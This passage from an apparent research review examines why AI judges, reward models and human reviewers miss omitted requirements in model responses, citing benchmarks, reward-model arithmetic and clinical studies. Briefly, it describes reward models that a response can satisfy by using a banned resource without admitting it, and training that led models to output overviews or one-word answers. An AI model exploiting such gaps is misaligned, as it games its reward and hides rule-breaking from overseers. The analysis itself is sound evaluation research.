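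These results warrant some caution. The lead author works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the team designed the pipeline itself. The pipeline also resembles the team's method for building the benchmark, since both begin by listing the facts in the transcript. A crude version with separately written prompts reached a similar D, which suggests that this resemblance doesn't fully explain the gain. The lead author, who is a physician, reviewed ten disagreements between the pipeline and an ordinary judge and sided with the pipeline every time, but this wasn't an independent review. The team has released its data and prompts, so others can check the work.

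The thresholds also failed to transfer to real notes from commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found no problem. The optimised prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of those apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the reviewers missed, because real notes leave out more than the repaired ones. With a new threshold, the optimised prompt detected 32.2% of the notes with a verified omission, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%.

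### From a request to a checklist

The same method also applies to ordinary requests. A model lists what a good response must do, including what the user's purpose implies, and a judge then checks the response against each item. This is easy for the vegetarian menu because the prompt states the constraints. Even a judge that misses the roast lamb when asked for a general opinion would probably find it when asked whether every dish is vegetarian.

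The car-wash question is harder. A model might decide that a good response chooses between walking and driving, takes the distance into account and gives a reason. "Walk, because it is only 50 metres and saves fuel" does all of that. The response fails only if the list includes an item such as "the car ends up at the car wash". The chance of catching the failure is

P(caught) = P(requirement is listed) × P(judge marks it unmet, given that it is listed)

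If the model lists the requirement 60% of the time and the judge then recognises the failure 90% of the time, the check catches 54% of failures. Even with a perfect judge, it would catch only 60%.

Medical notes are a favourable case for the first factor. The transcript contains every fact the list needs, and Fox's extraction step recovered 646 of 650 facts people had written down for the same consultations. But a request may not mention its defining constraint, and the prominent detail that misled the model answering the question could also mislead the model writing the list. Telling models to state the task or list its conditions has had mixed results on such questions.

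Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that models are generally worse at producing a complete list than at judging single items. In one test, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as containing a double letter. Depending on model size, F1 was between 0.60 and 0.77 when models judged the words one at a time, but only between 0.26 and 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. Extended reasoning almost closed the gap for GPT-5.1. However, that test gave models a simple rule to apply, and no such rule generates the unstated requirements of a request.

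A second model can't be relied on to repair the list either. When models reviewed lists with planted errors, they found unnecessary entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. A reviewer can read and question an unnecessary requirement because it is on the list, so a review is likely to shorten a list more than it completes it. Chen and colleagues also saw models invent requirements. Test suites that models wrote for computer programs accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct solutions. An invented requirement in a checklist makes a judge reject good answers, much as the judge in Li's experiment did when its instructions described a constraint that no longer applied.

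The best-known benchmarks of this kind avoid part of the problem by having people write the checklists. *InFoBench* (2024) splits each instruction into yes-or-no questions and reports the share answered yes, a per-constraint rate. For a request to make a questionnaire that helps hotel guests write reviews, the questions are whether the text is a questionnaire, is designed for hotel guests and helps them write reviews. The first question states a defining constraint but counts for only a third of the score, so a helpful leaflet of tips that a judge failed on that question alone would still score 67%. *TOWER* (2024) proposes arranging such questions in a tree and weighting them accordingly.

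Experts wrote both the prompts and the checklists, or rubrics, for the 1,645 conversations in *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). A response passes only if it meets every criterion. GPT-5 passed 77.9% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. Like any all-constraints rate, this treats every failure alike. In one example about hiking trails, a response fails if it doesn't recommend five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, and it also fails if its headings aren't bold, italic and underlined.

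Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so He and colleagues trained a model to write them. Its rubrics matched the experts' with an F1 of 0.790, up from 0.639 before training. F1 combines missing and unnecessary criteria, so it doesn't show how many criteria the model left out. If the two errors were equally common, the model would have missed about one criterion in five, and the score doesn't show whether those were minor.

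*Beyond Omission* (2026) comes closer to separating defining constraints from the rest. It uses the prompt to list the information a response must contain, and marks an item as critical if omitting it alone would create a material risk or defeat the task. The three models tested omitted critical items about equally often in Bengali and English, but the two open-weight models covered less of the required information and succeeded less often in Bengali. Checking only for critical omissions would have missed that difference, so a pass/fail check on the defining constraint needs to be paired with a measure of overall quality.

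### Judges that pass too much

Even with the right checklist, a judge may mark unmet requirements as met. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with programmatic checks of responses to prompts containing several checkable instructions. The table shows the share of responses that followed every instruction, according to GPT-4o and according to the programs.

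| Instructions per prompt | GPT-4o as judge | Program |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.5% | 57.4% |
| 10 | 65.7% | 21.3% |

With ten instructions, the judge wrongly passed at least 44.4% of all responses. Since 78.7% of the responses had failed the program's check, that is more than half of those that should have failed.

A small bias on each instruction is enough to produce this. If failures were independent, the judge's all-constraints rate of 65.7% with ten instructions would mean that it passed each one about 96% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), while the program's 21.3% would mean about 86%. With five instructions, the figures are about 96% for the judge and 89% for the program. On this rough calculation, the judge passed each instruction almost as often in the longer lists, although compliance had fallen.

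The instructions in that experiment concerned things like length, keywords and capital letters, and GPT-4o is an old model that had to judge without examples. The inflation may therefore reflect poor counting more than a failure to notice missing content. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), an even older test, found a similar weakness. GPT-4 chose the better of two responses every time in ordinary cases but only 46.6% of the time when they differed on a wording constraint, slightly worse than guessing.

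*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with newer judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge received an instruction, a response and a list of constraints, and rated each constraint as fully met, partly met or not met. People had labelled all 653 constraints, which cover content as well as form. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the human labels 85.8% of the time.

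That figure is much less impressive than it looks, because people had marked 555 of the 653 constraints as met, so a judge that always answered yes would agree with them 85.0% of the time. Only three of the 11 judge configurations beat that, and none by as much as one percentage point. The judges did detect some failures, and they scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on a measure that gives the three labels equal weight, compared with 0.31 for always answering yes. But most judges called a partly met constraint fully met more often than they labelled it correctly. If that constraint defines the request, the error could turn a failed answer into a pass.

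Lee and colleagues use one label for both constraints that a response violates and those it ignores, so their results don't isolate omissions. This distinction matters when applying the findings from medical notes to other requests. A judge can point to roast lamb in a vegetarian menu, or to the advice to walk to a car wash once it takes the car into account. Such violations should be easier for judges to detect than a fact missing from a note. The cookbook summary that never mentions gluten is closer to the medical case, because no sentence in it is wrong.

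None of these studies tests judges on requests with an implied defining constraint and no checklist. Li's judge had the correct answer in its instructions, so its results don't show whether a judge would notice a missing constraint unaided. The CORE-100 pairs would suit a test of this. Giving judges only the question and a response that recommends the wrong action would show whether they notice the problem, and the versions without the constraint would show whether they also object when there is no problem.

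### What the judge has to see

A judge can't check a requirement that it never receives. If a user mentions a guest's gluten intolerance and asks for a recipe twenty messages later, a judge that reads only the last message and the recipe has no basis for penalizing flour. The same happens when an operator puts rules in a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) and the judge receives only the user's question.

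Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested judges with and without the material that a response had to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages didn't include the cost, although one of them gave a price range. A judge given only the reply found nothing wrong in three attempts, but it caught the error when it was also given the passages.

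On a benchmark of claims that people had checked against source documents, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The worst judge with the source did far better than the best one without it, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of ten or more. On another set of texts, the most relevant 11% of the source was enough to preserve 98% of the recall that the full source gave.

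In a further experiment, Kumar and colleagues separated the effect of showing the judge the source from that of stating the requirements. Showing the source accounted for the increase in errors found. Stating the requirements produced the largest drop in false complaints, 3.59 fewer per error-free answer, apparently because a judge without them makes up its own objections.

Those objections can make a response worse when a model acts on them. On prompts from IFEval, responses initially met 84% of their constraints. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback gave 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed constraints gave 90%. Hiding the whole task is an extreme condition, but the feedback did nearly as much damage in a smaller, exploratory test where the judge saw the user's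 request without the constraints.

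## Whether learned reward models penalise a missing requirement

An AI judge gets its criteria in a prompt, but a reward model has to learn them from people's comparisons of responses.

### What a comparison can teach

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. For a request x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

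Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training minimises a loss, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write for each pair as

loss = log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss shrinks as the reward model scores the chosen response further above the rejected one. The label shows only which response people chose, not whether they chose it for meeting a constraint or for reading well, or whether it was acceptable. If both responses recommend walking to the car wash, the model can learn from the pair only which version of the wrong advice people preferred.

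Suppose a reward model is trained on 100 pairs of responses. In 96 pairs, both responses meet the defining constraint and one is longer and more polished. Raters choose the polished one 72 times. In the other four, only the plain response meets the constraint, and raters choose it three times (one rater misses the omission). The reward adds a for polish and b for meeting the constraint. The 96 pairs fit best when σ(a) = 0.75, which makes a about 1.1. The four fit best when σ(b − a) = 0.75, which makes b about 2.2. So four pairs are enough, in principle, to give the constraint twice the weight of polish.

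But a model that knows only about polish fits the same data almost as well:

| | Polish and constraint | Polish only |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs ordered correctly | 75 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Average loss | 0.562 | 0.583 |
| Probability it gives to the plain, compliant response winning | 75% | 27% |

Training therefore pushes only weakly towards the first model. A real reward model also has no ready-made weight for "meets the defining constraint", since the constraint may be a diet in one pair and an opening day in the next. If the compliant response in those four pairs had also been the polished one, the reward model could have fit the data without learning the constraint. But a reward model usually starts out as a language model that can already read the request, so it may learn more from four examples than this arithmetic suggests.

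### Accuracy when one constraint is broken

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested six reward models on 444 pairs of responses. One response in each pair meets every constraint in the instruction and the other breaks at least one. Guessing would pick the better response 50% of the time. The test is called IFBench, but it is unrelated to Ai2's benchmark of the same name, which tests the models that write the responses.

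| Constraints broken by the worse response | Pairs | Accuracy of the six reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 47 | 72.3–87.2% |
| Two | 133 | 61.7–69.2% |
| One | 264 | 53.8–59.8% |

With 264 pairs, guessing can easily produce 56%, so only three of the six models clearly beat chance in the last row. That row is the relevant one because a typical omission failure meets every constraint except the important one.

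RewardBench 2 has a category for precise instructions, with 160 prompts that each include a constraint such as avoiding the letter u. The reward model has to pick the one response in four that complies, so chance is 25%. This was the hardest of the six categories for all 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list, some of which are AI judges. Three of the reward models scored as follows, in percent:

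| Reward model | Precise instructions | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 68.8 | 91.8 | 97.6 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 37.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 95.4 |

The "focus" scores are encouraging. Malik and colleagues produced the bad responses in that category by having a model answer slightly altered versions of the prompt. For example, a user who wanted a vegetarian dinner menu might get an answer to "a dinner menu", which is much closer to an omission failure than a stray letter u is. The low scores on precise instructions may therefore exaggerate the risk for defining constraints. However, the team checked the method and not every response, so it is unclear how many responses miss a single condition and how many are obviously off topic.

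A stricter test gives much worse results. For Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, people judged 6,011 responses to 842 instructions. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. All responses to an instruction come from the same model, and annotators removed pairs that differed significantly in style or writing quality. The measure is Kendall's τ, which in its simplest form is

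τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The dedicated reward models scored between 0.02 and 0.13, where 0 is chance. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted to compare the responses, scored 0.51. If no scores are tied, a score of 0.13 means about 57% of pairs were ranked correctly, and 0.51 means about 76%. The best dedicated reward model was the Skywork model that also leads RewardBench 2. These low scores are what we would expect from the example of the 100 pairs, since a model that has mostly learned to score polish has little basis for choosing between two equally polished responses. Wen and colleagues list GPT-4o as the annotator for Peng's pairs, so labelling errors may have lowered the scores in that test.

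Reward models must learn more than style, though. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs a response that respects a particular user's requirements with one that doesn't. The reward models' preferences persisted after another model reworded every response.

Reward models do badly when they have to accept or reject a single response. *CompliBench* (2026) tested them on conversations in which an assistant must follow written guidelines. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B passed up to 97% of compliant turns but detected fewer than half of the violations. Another model detected up to 96% of violations but rejected most compliant turns. No reward model got more than 38% of whole conversations right.

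Part of the problem is the training formula. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. Training therefore never sets a score that means "acceptable", so a cut-off that works for one conversation may not work for another.

### The same response under different prompts

Researchers can test whether a reward depends on the request by keeping the responses and changing the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, using response pairs from two datasets on which a reward model had trained. When they replaced the prompts with others chosen at random, the gap between the two responses' scores stayed close to its original value on average. They explain that training data rarely show the same two responses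 under different prompts, so a model can widen every gap, and reduce the loss, by judging the responses alone. Similarly, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that deleting the problem statement barely changed the scores of worked solutions.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, by contrast, seem to find that reward models' scores depend on the prompt. They used seven reward models to score each response under its own prompt and under four random wrong ones. Depending on the model, 88% to 99% of responses scored highest under the right prompt, compared with 20% expected by chance. Even when the wrong prompt was for a related task, the average score fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations.

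The two results are compatible because one concerns the gap between two responses and the other concerns the score of a single response. Suppose that, for a request for a vegetarian menu, a plain vegetarian menu scores 4 and a polished menu with lamb scores 5. Under a question about income tax, both scores drop by 6. The reward model has clearly detected that neither menu answers a tax question, but it still ranks the lamb one point ahead. For an omission failure, the useful quantity is how much the gap changes when the constraint c is added to the request x:

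change = [r(x + c, A) − r(x + c, B)] − [r(x, A) − r(x, B)]

Response A meets the constraint and response B doesn't. If the change is zero, the constraint doesn't affect the ranking, even if both responses score badly under unrelated prompts.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four responses to the same task, and each response has its own prompt for which it is the right one. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A reward model that ignored the prompt would order exactly half of the pairs correctly, because scoring one response above another is right for the first response's prompt and wrong for the second's.

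The best reward model ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly and picked the right response out of four about 49% of the time. On the selectivity measure used for the car-wash pairs, 70.0% is 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.40 out of 1. The request therefore affects the ranking, but much less than it should. The responses differ mainly in formality, length, technical level and structure, so the result may not apply to a requirement about content, such as a diet.

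*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested prompts that included a "math book", and one version told the model not to use it. Without the ban, correct answers scored high whether or not they admitted using the book. With the ban, admitting it lowered the score. The reward model therefore responded to the prohibition, but a response could avoid the penalty by using the book without mentioning it.

Sensitivity to the prompt can also be undesirable. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a reward model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person.

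### Scoring requirements one at a time

Scoring requirements separately is an obvious remedy if a single score hides a missing one. Peng and colleagues added separate checks to an ordinary reward model. A language model extracts the stated constraints and writes a short program to test each one, and the share that pass is added to the reward. Accuracy on pairs with one broken constraint was 78.0%, compared with 59.5% for the reward model alone. Removing the checks lowered accuracy on all 444 pairs from 75.5% to 60.4%. The method covers only constraints that a program can test.

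Another approach is to train a reward model on labels for individual constraints. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) produces these labels without human raters by adding constraints to an instruction one at a time and collecting a response at each step. It labels the response written with the new constraint as meeting it and the response just before as failing it. This is close to the deletion test. Either label can be wrong, because a model may write a vegetarian menu by chance before anyone asks for one, or include lamb after the user has ruled it out.

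*Checklist feedback* also works for constraints that no program can check. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a large model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 instructions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. An AI judge, helped by programs where possible, scored pairs of responses on every question. The response with the higher weighted average won, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting pairs. For comparison, two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, picked the winners instead. The table shows the results in percent.

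| Who picked the winners | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench | FollowBench, all types | FollowBench, content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 72.5 | 75.0 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 75.8 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 73.8 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 58.4 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 66.4 |

The InFoBench figures are the share of individual constraints met, while the others are the share of responses that met every constraint. The last column, which covers content constraints, is the most relevant because these constraints narrow down what counts as an answer. One example is a request to explain how recent economic data might affect interest rates, taking inflation into account. Checklists helped most on these constraints. Yet on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, both reward models predicted the preferred response better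 than the checklists did in most categories. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a model trained with it will learn.

The weighted average has the problem described earlier for the vegetarian menu. One instruction is to explain how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The first item on its checklist, whether the text explains this, has a weight of 100. The other items are logical flow (90), covering several effects on incident command (80), leaving out irrelevant information (75) and being concise (75). A concise, orderly text about dyspraxia in general would fail the first and third items but could still score 240 of the 420 points, or 57%. If the judge also failed it for including irrelevant information, it would score 39%.

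A more basic weakness is that the list may be incomplete, as a judge's checklist may be. Early in the project, training on checklists led models to write an overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding an item to every list to check whether the response directly addresses the request. Yoon and colleagues saw a more extreme case of the same failure when they trained on verifiers alone and got one-word answers.

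The large model wrote the lists after seeing several responses of varying quality, so that it could include the ways they failed. People rated these lists 82.0 out of 100 for comprehensiveness, compared with 74.0 for lists made from the instruction alone, but GPT-4o rated the instruction-only lists higher, 69.2 to 64.8. The method depends on at least one response revealing the problem, and none does if they all recommend walking to the car wash without the car.

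*Rubric rewards* work the same way, using criteria written by experts or by a model trained on experts' examples. They share the weakness that the criteria may omit the decisive requirement.

### Cause or failed cure

The Skywork results are the best evidence here that preference training can cause omission failures. After training on Skywork's choices, the model met content constraints 52.8% of the time, down from 60.0%. But the scores in that column are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests a set of only 125 prompts, so the fall may be nine responses. With ArmoRM, the fall would be two. The drop on IFEval is even weaker evidence because it disappears under loose scoring, which suggests the trained model mostly added things like bold type or an introductory line and didn't drop more constraints. Both reward models improved the results on InFoBench.

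Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, provide evidence that the choice of pairs matters more than preference training itself. They trained the same Qwen model on 12,000 pairs built in different ways. After training on ordinary pairs of one passing and one failing response, the model fully followed 46.2% of FollowBench instructions, down from 50.9% before. After training on their own pairs, it fully followed 55.4% or 57.5%, depending on the source of the instructions. A Llama model showed the same pattern. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because the researchers score the benchmark differently.

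Their method takes an instruction, changes one constraint and collects responses to both versions. A response that wins under one version can then lose under the other, so a reward model can't learn such pairs by judging the response alone, the shortcut Mao and colleagues described. The method changes only constraints that a program can check, so it doesn't cover implied ones.

Omissions also occur without preference training, as they did in early neural translation systems. InstructGPT, which had preference training, satisfied explicit constraints more often than GPT-3.

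On balance, the evidence that preference training fails to remove omissions is much stronger than the evidence that it causes them. Some reward models may well make certain omissions more common, but the measured increases are small and inconsistent. A direct test would train several reward models on sets of response pairs that differ only in how often just one of the two responses meets the defining requirement, say in 4, 20 or 50 pairs out of 100. Each reward model would then be used to train a copy of the same assistant. If only the copy from the 4-in-100 set omitted more than it had before training, the mix of pairs would be the cause.

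## Whether people notice what is missing

A reward model can learn to penalise an omission only if the people who compared the responses noticed it. How likely they are to notice depends on what they can check the response against, which differs among users, paid raters and experts.

Users know what they wanted even if they left it out of the prompt, so a diner who needs step-free access will look for it in the answer. But people often ask because they don't know enough to check the reply. A host who has never cooked for someone who can't eat gluten may not know that most soy sauce contains wheat, so a recipe that uses it without a warning looks complete.

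A paid rater usually sees only the prompt and the response. The rater can check a stated constraint by rereading the prompt, but to check an unstated one, they have to work out what a stranger was trying to achieve.

An expert reviewing an AI-written draft has professional knowledge and often the source material. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that this isn't enough to catch omissions. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but nothing in the draft points to a case it should have cited, so the lawyer has to redo the research. The argument is most convincing in law, where the relevant cases could be anywhere. A doctor checking an AI-written note against the transcript of a consultation, by contrast, knows where to look for any missing fact.

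### Absence in psychology experiments

Animals and people learn more easily from the presence of a feature than from its absence, which psychologists call the *feature-positive effect*. Jenkins and Sainsbury (1970), in *Discrimination Learning with the Distinctive Feature on Positive or Negative Trials*, showed pigeons two displays that differed only in one small mark. For some birds, pecking brought food only when the mark was there, and for others only when it wasn't. The mark was equally informative for both groups, but the first group learned the difference and most of the second group kept pecking at both displays.

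In *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (Newman, Wolff and Hearst, 1980), students had to work out from feedback which sets of symbols were correct. They did so far more easily when a particular symbol was present in the correct sets than when it was absent from them. Nobody had told the students which symbol mattered, but a rater who reads "no nuts" in the prompt knows what to check. The effect therefore applies best to unstated requirements.

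Researchers call the corresponding finding about consumers *omission neglect*. In a typical experiment, participants read a short product description that leaves out important attributes and then rate the product. The review *Omission Neglect* (Kardes and Sanbonmatsu, 2003) describes people forming strong opinions from very little information because they don't notice what the description lacks. Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Herr (1992) found that people who knew more about a type of product were more likely to notice the gaps and gave more moderate ratings.

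Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, measured whether people notice what is missing. They showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate the share of failures each one caused. The full diagram had six specific branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other participants saw the diagram without three of the specific branches. Cars still fail for those reasons, so the share for "all other problems" should have grown to include them.

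With the full diagram, participants attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to vandalism and 7.8% to all other problems. Without the first three branches, "all other problems" should therefore have received

19.5% + 14.4% + 5.1% + 7.8% = 46.8%

It received 14.0%. The table shows this result along with those for a different set of missing branches and for car mechanics.

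| Participants | Branches removed | Correct share for "all other problems" | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Non-experts | Battery, fuel system, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics did better than the other participants, but they still gave the category for missing causes only about half of what it should have had. Part of the effect may come from people spreading their estimates evenly over the categories on the page, which would give each of four categories 25%. Either way, people treated the diagram as more complete than it was, even though it had a branch for missing causes. A response that recommends walking because of the distance and the fuel saved has no such branch to remind the reader that something else might matter.

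### What crowdworkers catch

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared the errors that crowdworkers reported in model responses with the researchers' own annotations of 300 examples, which served as a reference. The responses came from models of that time and included news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some responses cautious and others authoritative. The table shows the percentage of responses with each type of error, according to the crowdworkers and then the researchers.

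| Tone of the response | Factual error | Misrepresents the request | Breaks a format or length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about tone | 4.3 / 20.3 | 5.0 / 15.2 | 3.2 / 0.0 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1 / 12.5 | 8.5 / 14.6 | 9.0 / 4.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 / 24.6 | 2.6 / 19.3 | 2.0 / 0.0 |

Crowdworkers reported far fewer factual errors than the researchers, and the gap was widest for authoritative responses. Of the three types of response, these had the most factual errors by the researchers' count and the fewest by the crowdworkers'. The cautious responses contained fewer errors partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing. The table compares overall rates, so it doesn't show whether the researchers and crowdworkers flagged the same responses.

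None of the study's ten error types covers missing content, so a fluent summary that leaves out the main event could pass every check. The closest type is breaking a format or length rule. Crowdworkers reported this error more often than the researchers did, which doesn't suggest that they overlook stated requirements. But the researchers found so few of these errors that the comparison is weak evidence of how often crowdworkers miss them.

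Two other results suggest why raters might miss an omission. As an attention check, the study included some responses written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these lower over 97% of the time, so they notice when a response misses the request entirely. But they also marked these responses as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their judgement of each error. A good first impression could likewise lead raters to overlook an omission. Overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though better responses may just sound more assertive.

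More recent work on instruction following rarely tests the raters. IF-RewardBench and MCJudgeBench, for example, use human labels as the answer key, so they can't reveal omissions the labellers missed. The human raters on CORE-100 nearly always respected the constraint, but they were choosing an action themselves. A rater who first reads three confident sentences in favour of walking may do worse.

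### Doctors reading AI drafts

In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites each received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed each error before the reply was "sent" (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*). According to Fox and colleagues, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

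This seems to contradict psychological research, which predicts that omissions are harder to catch, but four flawed drafts are too few to establish that the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. If six of 20 physicians catch an error, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 52%. With samples this small, a considerable difference between two drafts could go unnoticed, and a different choice of errors might have produced a difference.

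The study also measured whether physicians corrected gaps, which doesn't quite show whether they noticed them. A physician who noticed a gap but thought it harmless would count as having missed it, and one who habitually rewrites drafts might fill a gap without noticing it.

The omissions may have been easier to find in this task than in the psychology experiments. A reply to a patient is short, and an experienced physician knows roughly what it should contain, so they can check the draft for specific content. The results on mechanics and knowledgeable consumers also suggest that experts notice more of what is missing but still overlook some of it.

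Having a draft may also have made the factual errors harder to catch. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. If a plausible draft has a similar effect on physicians, they could miss most errors of either kind, leaving little room for a difference between the two. The mammogram study didn't involve omissions, so this is only a plausible explanation.

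Radiologists had mixed results at noticing omissions in written reports. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 12 radiologists checked 100 reports containing 64 planted errors. The residents caught 25% and 50% of omissions, compared with 51.6% and 53.1% of all errors. But they caught only 33% of miscellaneous errors, such as wrong dates and units, so omissions weren't clearly the hardest type to catch. More senior radiologists caught 68.8% to 93.8% of all errors. These omissions were easier to check than most. In one example, the findings mention fluid in the sinuses but the conclusion says "Normal study", so a reader can find the gap by comparing two parts of the report.

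Doctors notice some omissions in everyday use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on AI summaries of patient records. When they reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented information. This doesn't show that omissions are easier to notice than inventions, because the summaries may have contained more omissions, and the comments can't include omissions that nobody noticed.

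It can also be unclear whether a missing item is an error. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one passage describing procedures that hadn't taken place. Six physicians also wrote notes on the same cases by hand, and 21 of the 36 relevant notes left out the same items as the AI. The study takes this as a sign that the items weren't critical, but the result would be the same if doctors and the model tended to overlook the same things. Every physician except the least experienced removed the invented procedures from the AI drafts.

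The study of patient messages is good evidence that experts miss most errors when they review AI drafts, but only weak evidence that omissions are as easy to catch as other errors. The psychological findings probably apply more to a crowdworker or a user who lacks the relevant knowledge than to a physician.

### Whether checklists and AI flags help

If people overlook omissions because nothing brings the missing item to mind, naming the requirements before they read should help. *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (Kardes et al., 2006) supports this, reporting that people who first considered their criteria were less easily swayed by an incomplete product description. Similarly, listing the facts first helped AI judges detect omissions in clinical notes.

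Hosking and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Some crowdworkers checked for specific errors before giving an overall score, while others gave only the score. For almost every type of error, the first group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors reported. A checklist can therefore change what a rating reflects, but this doesn't show that the raters found more real errors.

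Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested AI flags for missing content in medical summaries. A model scores every sentence of the source for its importance and for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The software flags a sentence u when both scores reach a threshold:

importance(u) ≥ τ and non-coverage(u) ≥ γ

The researchers set the two thresholds together on labelled documents, aiming for the software to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. Setting them separately isn't safe, because a sentence that passes the first test can still fail the second. When they set only the importance threshold this way and then added a fixed coverage test, the software missed between 18.8% and 49.8% of omissions, depending on the type of document.

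Three clinicians then completed 75 reviews, 37 of them with flags. They had the source beside the summary and were asked to highlight important content missing from the summary. The table shows the share of omissions they found, averaged over reviews.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Flagged by the software | – | 56.7% |
| Highlighted or flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
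| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Even clinicians who were looking for omissions, with the source in front of them, found only half of them. Some of the misses may be differences of opinion, since GPT-5 decided which sentences counted as omissions. In a separate check, two clinicians didn't fully agree with each other about which sentences counted.

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% says little about whether the flags helped the clinicians, because it counts every omission that the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Suppose the clinicians had ignored all the flags and continued to find 50.4% of omissions. If the software's misses were unrelated to theirs, the combined share would have been

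1 − (1 − 0.504) × (1 − 0.567) ≈ 78.5%

That is almost exactly the measured result. The clinicians' own highlights are the better test. They rose by 9.9 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). An automated check of the edited summaries also found that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags. Bedi and colleagues call the study preliminary, and three readers are too few to rule out a real benefit.

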